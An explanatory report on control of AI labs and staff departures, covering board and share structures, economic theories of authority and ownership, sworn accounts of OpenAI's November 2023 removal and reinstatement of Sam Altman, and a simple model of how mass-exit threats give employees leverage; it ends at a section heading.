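# Governance and staff departures in AI labs: who holds control, what keeps people, and what happens when key staff leave

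## What an AI lab can lose when staff leave

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab formally answers to a controlling body, such as a board of directors, a foundation, a trust, a group of founders or a parent company. Each also depends on a fairly small number of researchers who can resign and whom competitors would gladly hire. Control of a lab therefore depends partly on its legal structure and partly on whether those researchers stay.

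Defection risk is the chance that people a lab depends on will leave for a rival or start one; the word "defection" implies no blame here. Key-person risk is the loss an organisation would suffer if one particular person left. If a team of engineers get outside offers every week but each could be replaced within a month, the lab faces defection risk but little key-person risk. The opposite is true of a chief scientist whom nobody could replace but who has no wish to move.

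### What the lab owns and what goes home at night

A lab owns its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the code that trains and serves the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The lab also owns or licenses its data, holds contracts for compute (the use of specialised chips in data centres), and has a brand and customers. It keeps all of this when an employee resigns. After Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Such commitments give a lab access to chips, but it would still owe the money if it lost the people who knew how to use them.

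When people leave, a lab can lose their tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down in code or documents, such as what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong or why the team dropped a promising method two years ago. The lab can also lose their judgment about which experiments to run. Large runs are expensive, so no lab can try everything at full scale, and someone who can tell from small tests which idea will work at that scale saves a great deal of compute.

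A working team is harder to move to another lab than one person's skill. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, whose work Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise* summarises, distinguish skills useful across an industry from skills useful in only one firm. In their example, a machinist who knows a special aircraft lathe can take that skill to any aircraft maker. The investment most specific to a single firm, on their account, is a person's ties to colleagues. By the same reasoning, a researcher can use knowledge of how to train large models anywhere, but knowing which colleague to ask about a strange result is of little use at another lab unless that colleague moves too. This is one reason to treat a whole team's departure as a greater loss than the same number of separate resignations.

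Well-known researchers also attract other researchers, and they continue to do so after they leave. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026). By December the company had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

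A lab can also lose ideas when staff leave. Zingales (2000) points out in *In Search of New Foundations* that an employee who thinks of a new product can usually choose whether to pursue it inside the company or outside, and that the law stops only flagrant cases. He cites a finding that people who had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job founded 71 per cent of the firms on the Inc 500, a list of fast-growing young American companies. The figure covers only successful firms, so it doesn't measure how often employees with good ideas leave.

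AI models now do some of this work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. If so, some know-how that employees used to carry in their heads may now be stored in models and logs, which the lab owns. But Anthropic also warned that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies on its models, and the few people who still understand the whole system would then matter more than before. "Large and growing" is not a measurement, and it doesn't show which of these effects is bigger.

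### Boards, shares and public purposes

A company's board of directors has legal charge of it. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and approves the largest decisions, but does not run the company from day to day. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) lists only a few matters on which shareholders have the formal say: fundamental changes such as a merger or a new corporate charter, certain conflicts of interest among directors, and the election of directors. Electing directors is the most important of these powers because whoever can elect a majority of the board can indirectly replace the chief executive.

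A share normally carries two rights. The voting right is a say in the few matters that shareholders decide. The economic right is a claim on the company's money, through dividends or part of the proceeds if someone buys the company. The two rights usually come together, but they can be separated, and AI labs have often done this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes one class of share, held mainly by business partners, that has economic rights but almost no votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company holds another class, which elects a majority of the board but has no economic rights. An investor can therefore have billions of dollars in a lab without any say in who runs it.

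Two further arrangements give a public purpose some legal weight. A nonprofit cannot pay out profits to owners, and its directors must serve its stated mission. When a nonprofit is the parent of a company, it can choose the company's directors, while the company raises money and pays staff as a business would. A public benefit corporation (PBC), which needs no nonprofit parent, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its charter's purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance these interests leaves directors enough discretion that two boards could reach opposite decisions about the same product and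 both comply.

### Formal and effective control

The rights above are all forms of formal control, the legal right to decide. Effective control is the ability to make a decision hold in practice, and it depends on staff, investors and suppliers cooperating.

Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of a very similar distinction, between formal and real authority. A principal, such as a board, has the right to choose a project. An agent, such as the management, investigates the options and recommends one. The principal learns how good the options are with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project it likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a board is informed one time in five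 and its managers nine times in ten, the managers effectively decide 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the time. How much this harms the board depends on how far the two sides want the same things. If the managers' favourite project is nearly as good for the board as its own favourite, approval without scrutiny does little harm.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal (here, the board) could always overrule the subordinate (management) if it knew enough. They chose the payoffs so that the subordinate never has reason to quit, and they note that quitting would naturally enter the model if the principal's choice could hurt the subordinate badly. That case matters a great deal for AI labs, because even a perfectly informed board can make a decision that causes staff to leave en masse.

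The British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi lost senior staff and major clients after a dispute over pay. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself. The stock had done badly for years, and the shareholders, including American fund managers who held 30 per cent of the shares, voted the package down. According to Zingales, Saatchi then left, several senior executives resigned soon after, and together with Saatchi's brother they opened a rival agency that quickly won some of the old firm's most important accounts. The shareholders had the legal right to reject the package, but that right did little to protect the business that gave their shares value. This is one case, told by economists whose theory it suits, and departing staff can take advertising clients with them more easily than they can take a data centre. The best-known AI counterpart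 is the removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

### Why ownership gives less power over scarce people

Economists have a fairly exact account of why ownership normally gives control over staff and where that control ends. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines owning an asset as being able to exclude other people from using it. An employee who needs the asset to be productive will try to please whoever can deny them access to it.

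Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one customer, a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 of his own money learning a cuisine, which would let him provide a service worth 240 to the tycoon. Nobody can write a reliable contract in advance, so everyone whose agreement is needed will bargain over the 240 afterwards and split it evenly. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. He can expect only a third, or 80, which wouldn't cover his spending, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace and his agreement isn't needed. The chef then gets half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. Ownership of the yacht therefore affects whether the chef learns the cuisine, even though nobody orders him to do so.

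Hart and Moore's yacht example depends on there being "no other yachts cruising nearby", but a senior AI researcher has several other labs to choose from. The best researchers are very scarce, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages reaching hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite. Losing access to one lab's computers is a weak threat to someone with an offer from another lab that has comparable ones. Hart and Moore acknowledge that without any nonhuman assets, "it is unclear what authority or control means". *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (Moore, 1991) adds that human capital "cannot be bought or sold".

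It is open to dispute how close an AI lab comes to being a firm whose only assets are its people. The business adviser Ram Charan thought that OpenAI had reached that point in 2023. His article *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent* described a firm with no physical plant, whose staff could "disappear at will" and set up a competitor. That understates the importance of hardware. Frontier research needs vast amounts of compute, which researchers do not own, so a team that leaves must find somebody else's chips. *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (Holmstrom, 1999) describes the same pattern, in which firms own essentially all the productive assets and employees bring only human capital, and uses it as an objection to Hart and Moore's theory. Owning compute gives the handful of firms that have it a good deal of power over researchers as a group, but it gives any one of those firms much less power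 over a researcher whom the others want.

Economists disagree about who should have formal control when insiders can quit, and the same disagreement runs through most arguments about lab governance. Zingales contrasts two positions. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that the ability to quit already gives insiders a strong bargaining position, so the outsiders who put up the money need formal rights as protection. Rajan and Zingales found that it can instead be efficient to give formal control to people who already have power in practice, such as workers who can easily leave. If the interest to be protected is a public mission rather than investors' money, the first position becomes an argument for a strong independent board and the second an argument for giving staff a vote.

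### Kinds of departure

The departures most often in the news are those of individual senior staff. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in the same week of June 2026 that they were leaving, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. The damage depends partly on when someone leaves. According to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), Tulloch delayed leaving until Meta had launched its Muse models, so the company lost any work he might have done next but still had him through the launch.

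A lab can also lose several people at once. MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026) reports that Dean left with several Google colleagues and that Google agreed to invest in their company. Google keeps a financial interest in what they produce but can no longer assign them to work on its own models.

A founder's departure can remove authority that no successor inherits, and sometimes votes as well. It need not involve a resignation. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost's *谷歌AI大换血，背后究竟发生了什么？*

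In a protest resignation, an employee leaves and publicly explains the departure as an objection to the lab's conduct, so the lab loses reputation as well as know-how. In a mass-exit threat, many employees jointly say they will leave unless the lab reverses a decision, and the lab keeps them if it does.

Where departing staff go matters as much as how many leave. A researcher who joins a rival weakens one lab and strengthens another. Staff who start a new lab need time to find money and chips, but their lab may keep drawing people from the old one for years. Someone who leaves the field takes know-how away from the lab without giving it to a competitor. Having money makes leaving the field easier. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, noted that many of its staff were about to become millionaires,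 if not billionaires, and asked whether they would stay.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for how unhappy members of an organisation can respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, and voice means any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs from within. Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, describes voice as ranging from faint grumbling to violent protest. Voice usually takes more effort than leaving, and people bother with it only if they expect some influence. Loyalty also affects the choice. Lowenstein (2025) applies Hirschman's ideas to an unhappy employee deciding whether to complain to the boss or quit, and to the boss deciding how far to give way.

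Staff at AI labs tend to combine objecting with leaving. They may threaten to leave en masse to back up an objection, or resign in protest, which can prompt those who remain to object too. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, Curi reports. Staff elsewhere have objected without leaving. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised openly. Researchers also say that they helped to push OpenAI towards accepting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson instead credited what the company was seeing in its own technology, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much influence each had.

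Employers can respond to staff who voice dissent by shutting them out, a power that Hart and Moore put at the centre of ownership. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which it said breached the trust it needs to keep its systems secure. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits.

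## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss him.

For two years, outsiders relied largely on anonymous accounts of what happened. Witnesses have since described much of it under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company and Altman in 2024. The case produced internal messages, depositions (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial) and three weeks of testimony to a jury in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Several of the witnesses own large stakes in OpenAI or run competing companies, and they contradict one another on important points.

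### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted to create advanced AI for the benefit of humanity and worried about any one person or profit-seeking company controlling it. By 2017 they had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted control of the for-profit arm, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

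In 2019 the nonprofit set up a capped-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but each stake had a maximum payout. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that OpenAI told the court it needed this structure to pay for large-scale AI development.

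OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

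Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, but it had no seat on the board and could not appoint or remove directors. In return for its investment, it got a claim on OpenAI's capped profits and a licence to its technology. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. In a 2022 email quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". He asked for a new agreement that would also pass OpenAI's know-how to Microsoft. The licence and computers left Microsoft well placed to continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft.

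By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four. The three independent directors now needed only one insider to join them.

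Sutskever was that insider. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he agreed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board might replace Altman, which required a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because it had not seemed feasible until the departures.

### From the vote to the settlement

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They kept the document from Altman and Brockman.

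At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with his directors, according to De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*. Sutskever told him he was fired. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman from the board while asking him to stay on as president, and he resigned that evening. Three senior researchers then resigned too. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

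The remaining executives met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which they said would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit whose mission concerns the safe arrival of AGI could in principle serve it by ceasing to exist. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

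McCauley testified that the directors had meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever, who might have been best able to explain the decision to researchers, stayed off the internet for most of the weekend, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever recalled that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told her fellow directors of an offer under which Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. By his account, they were excited by the idea but saw practical obstacles,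 which he could not name, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. This is one opponent's memory of a short conversation two years earlier, so it is better evidence that the talks took place than of how much each director wanted a merger.

By Sunday 19 November the board was negotiating over Altman's return. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, from early that evening into Monday morning. D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new configuration, which Altman and Nadella had told him would not work. Murati, still interim chief executive, had already rehired Altman and told him that D'Angelo knew. Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati replied that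 it was "very bad".

That night the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. It also said in a statement that it stood by its decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit at Microsoft, and he offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

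On Monday 20 November, employees told the board in a letter that they might leave for the new Microsoft unit unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed; Field puts the number above 750. Murati's name came first. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that morning that Sutskever had signed too, three days after dismissing Altman on the board's behalf, and had said publicly that he deeply regretted his part. The threat carried so much weight largely because of Microsoft's offer and what the staff stood to lose.

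Talks continued through Tuesday. Late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. The old board therefore won some concessions, although it failed to keep Altman from running the company.

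Microsoft had influence over the new board before it had a formal role on it. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, and that one of the 14 later joined. He described their input as suggestions. A week after the settlement, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

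### What the directors had against Altman

The directors removed Altman over repeated conduct rather than a single act. In video testimony reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. She said the decision began to take shape when Sutskever approached her with his own concerns.

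McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors candidly informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board that knows little approves whatever management proposes, and most of what OpenAI's directors knew came from Altman. McCauley said that by 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described repeated crises caused by his conduct, and a toxic culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty.

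Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who had left earlier in 2023, supported part of this. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

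Sutskever made the fullest case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. Reuters reports that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition supports the narrower claim that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and compiled the memo after one or all of the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots.

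The examples in the memo were mostly about management. Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would run. Before Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, he had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman dismissed. Sutskever also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing these conditions. Asked about this in 2025, Sutskever said his overall sense was that the conditions had been unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

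Of the disputes, the one about safety review bore most directly on OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that examined models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the safety board's review, and that this was untrue (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, whose account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she sent the model through the review anyway.

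Sutskever's memo included a section on a dispute of this kind over GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer later asked Schizer to assume a more serious version, in which Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati meant this model, her evidence contradicts the first half of that assumption, because she said the review took place. That would leave the allegation that Altman misreported a colleague's legal opinion, which is serious for a board that relies on his word, but much less serious than releasing an unreviewed model.

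Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and attributed some of the conflict to misunderstandings. He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations and criticised how the board had handled his removal. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so. Taylor, who has chaired the board since the settlement, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors.

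Taylor's experience covers the years after the dismissal, so it cannot settle what happened before it. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, who all worked closely with Altman, testified under oath to a similar pattern in the earlier period. Their accounts were not fully independent, because much of what the other directors knew came through Sutskever, and much of what he knew came from Murati.

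### How the board prepared its decision

Sutskever had voted with the board's majority, but his deposition reflects badly on its methods. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. For a passage about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, Sutskever relied on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and did not ask Lightcap about it. OpenAI's lawyer went through several other people named in the memo. Sutskever had not questioned any of them about the matters in it because, he said, it "didn't occur to me".

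He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had done so, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about it. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand information should lead to further investigation. He did not say that he had since learned facts that changed his view of Altman.

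The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Interviewing a dozen executives would probably have alerted Altman. But the need for surprise ended at noon on Friday, and the directors still did not explain themselves in detail. Nadella told the jury that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour they had alleged, and he called the affair "amateur city". Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification, though by Sunday night she was telling Altman that they had explained all their reasons to her.

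Sutskever said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced "in board matters". At trial he added that it had accepted poor legal advice. A *Wall Street Journal* article reported that he had expected employees to cheer. He denied this under oath and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Sutskever knew the researchers better than any other director did and had considered the decision for a year, but even by his own account he did not foresee that they would object.

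Relations on the board were already poor, which complicates the board's account of its actions. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

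Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. His testimony against Altman is more believable because it went against his financial interest, although he also now runs a competing lab, Safe Superintelligence. His criticism of the board's process was convenient for OpenAI, but it consists mostly of admissions about what he had failed to check.

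### Murati's double role

Murati supplied much of the evidence for Altman's removal and then led the public demand for his return. Her complaints went back at least to September 2022, when she wrote a document, apparently shared with Altman, describing constant panic, shifting priorities and a habit of doing everything at once. She wrote it more than a year before the dismissal, so hindsight could not have influenced it. She testified that she stood by the criticism and that her concerns were "completely management related". She said Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another and made her job harder.

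Murati also said that she had wanted Altman to stay. After the board removed him, she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and feared the company "completely blowing up". Her messages from the weekend support this account. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement that would hold the team together, because it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI. She could have believed that Altman managed badly and still concluded that removing him suddenly would do more harm. Her two positions are consistent if she never wanted her complaints to lead to his dismissal, but it is unclear from Field's reporting and the sworn evidence how far she wanted that outcome. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time".

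Toner told the court that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor in it. Toner said Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board's best evidence came from Murati, the interim chief executive, who was not defending the decision, and publishing that evidence would have pointed to her as its source.

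The two sides disagree even about how Murati stopped being interim chief executive. The staff complained in their letter that the board had replaced her against the company's interests. Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she did not want the post unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Murati texted Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her, which is consistent with either account.

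By then she was working against the board. She told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi". On Monday morning she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign", citing Sutskever's signature on "our petition". Sutskever has explained his change of side much as she explained hers. He said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, but he still defended his reasons for wanting Altman removed.

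Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 to start their own labs. Sutskever resigned in May, and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but kept the full report private.

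WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. These findings are compatible because directors may lawfully dismiss a chief executive they could also have kept. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

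The lawyers also found that the directors had expected Altman's removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. OpenAI announced that the new board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

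Two members of the board formed through Altman's return had commissioned this review, and outsiders have never been able to check its reasoning. Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too removed from the process to judge its integrity. His account of the hurried and incomplete preparation closely matches WilmerHale's criticism, so that part of the summary is fairly reliable.

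WilmerHale's finding about safety may be accurate about what set off the dismissal, but it leaves out why a loss of trust seemed so serious to directors whose job was to oversee a potentially dangerous technology. Murati described her complaints as purely about management, which supports the finding, and none of the sworn accounts suggests that the directors acted because they thought a particular model was dangerous. However, the directors did hear that Altman had misrepresented whether a model needed a safety review, and McCauley testified that their doubts about oversight grew at a time when the stakes for AI safety were going to get "a lot higher".

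### What the jury decided in Musk's suit

Musk's lawsuit claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit, both men removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled. He did not sue over Altman's dismissal, but his lawyers cited the events of November 2023 as evidence that the two executives were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission.

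On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Both of his main claims had a three-year time limit, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) explains. Musk argued that he realised what was happening only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, but the jurors concluded that he had already known enough over three years before he filed. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed with them and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, which the jury had not needed to decide.

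The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had misled his directors, or whether they were right to dismiss him. Musk filed in 2024, so the finding that he had waited more than three years must rest on events well before the dismissal in November 2023. Gonzalez Rogers also repeatedly barred both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, on the ground that the trial was about a charitable trust. As a result, the testimony covers who told whom what in much more detail than whether the directors' fears about the technology were sound.

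Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. By late May, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

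## How staff gain power by threatening to leave

OpenAI's directors agreed to reinstate Sam Altman within five days of dismissing him. Only a handful of people had resigned, but the directors gave in because nearly everyone else might follow. Staff rarely manage to make such a threat, because quitting alone is a very different choice from quitting with everyone else.

### A choice that depends on what colleagues do

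An employee thinking of leaving has to guess how many colleagues will also leave, whether another job is available, and what the company's shares will be worth if the lab fails. The shares keep their value if one engineer leaves, but may be worth almost nothing if most of the researchers do.

Suppose, for illustration, that staying is worth $4 million to each employee in pay and shares over the next few years if nobody leaves. That value falls in proportion to the share of staff who leave, to $2 million if half leave and nothing if all do. Someone who quits without another job lined up can expect $1 million. If an employee expects a fraction *x* of the staff to leave, staying is worth 4 × (1 − *x*) million dollars, which is less than $1 million when *x* is above 0.75. The employee is therefore better off leaving only if they expect more than three-quarters of the staff to go.

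Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, because no employee gains by doing the opposite of what they expect their colleagues to do. A lab can move from one outcome to the other without any change in its technology or pay if staff change their minds about what their colleagues will do.

Now suppose that a rich competitor offers a job to every member of staff, which raises the value of leaving to $2.4 million. The tipping point drops to 40 per cent, because 4 × (1 − 0.4) = 2.4. The offer also spares hundreds of people from competing with one another for the same jobs in the same month. If the offer is public, each employee knows that the others have it too and can expect them to seriously consider leaving.

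The decision that staff object to may make staying less attractive. If it cancels a planned share sale, for instance, staying might be worth at most $3 million instead of $4 million. This lowers the tipping point with or without the job offer.

| Share of staff at which leaving becomes the better choice | No job offer (leaving worth $1m) | Job offer to everyone (leaving worth $2.4m) |
|---|---|---|
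| Share sale goes ahead (staying worth up to $4m) | 75% | 40% |
| Share sale falls through (staying worth up to $3m) | 67% | 20% |

Employees differ in how many colleagues would have to leave before they did. A few would leave whatever the others did. Their departures may persuade people who needed only a few others to go first, and those departures may in turn persuade more cautious staff.

Most people in this position would rather stay, because they do best if the lab reverses its decision and their jobs and shares keep their full value. A joint threat to leave can get them that result, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Employees can also use the signatures to estimate how many others might leave, though some people who would never leave will also sign.

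### The threat to OpenAI in 2023

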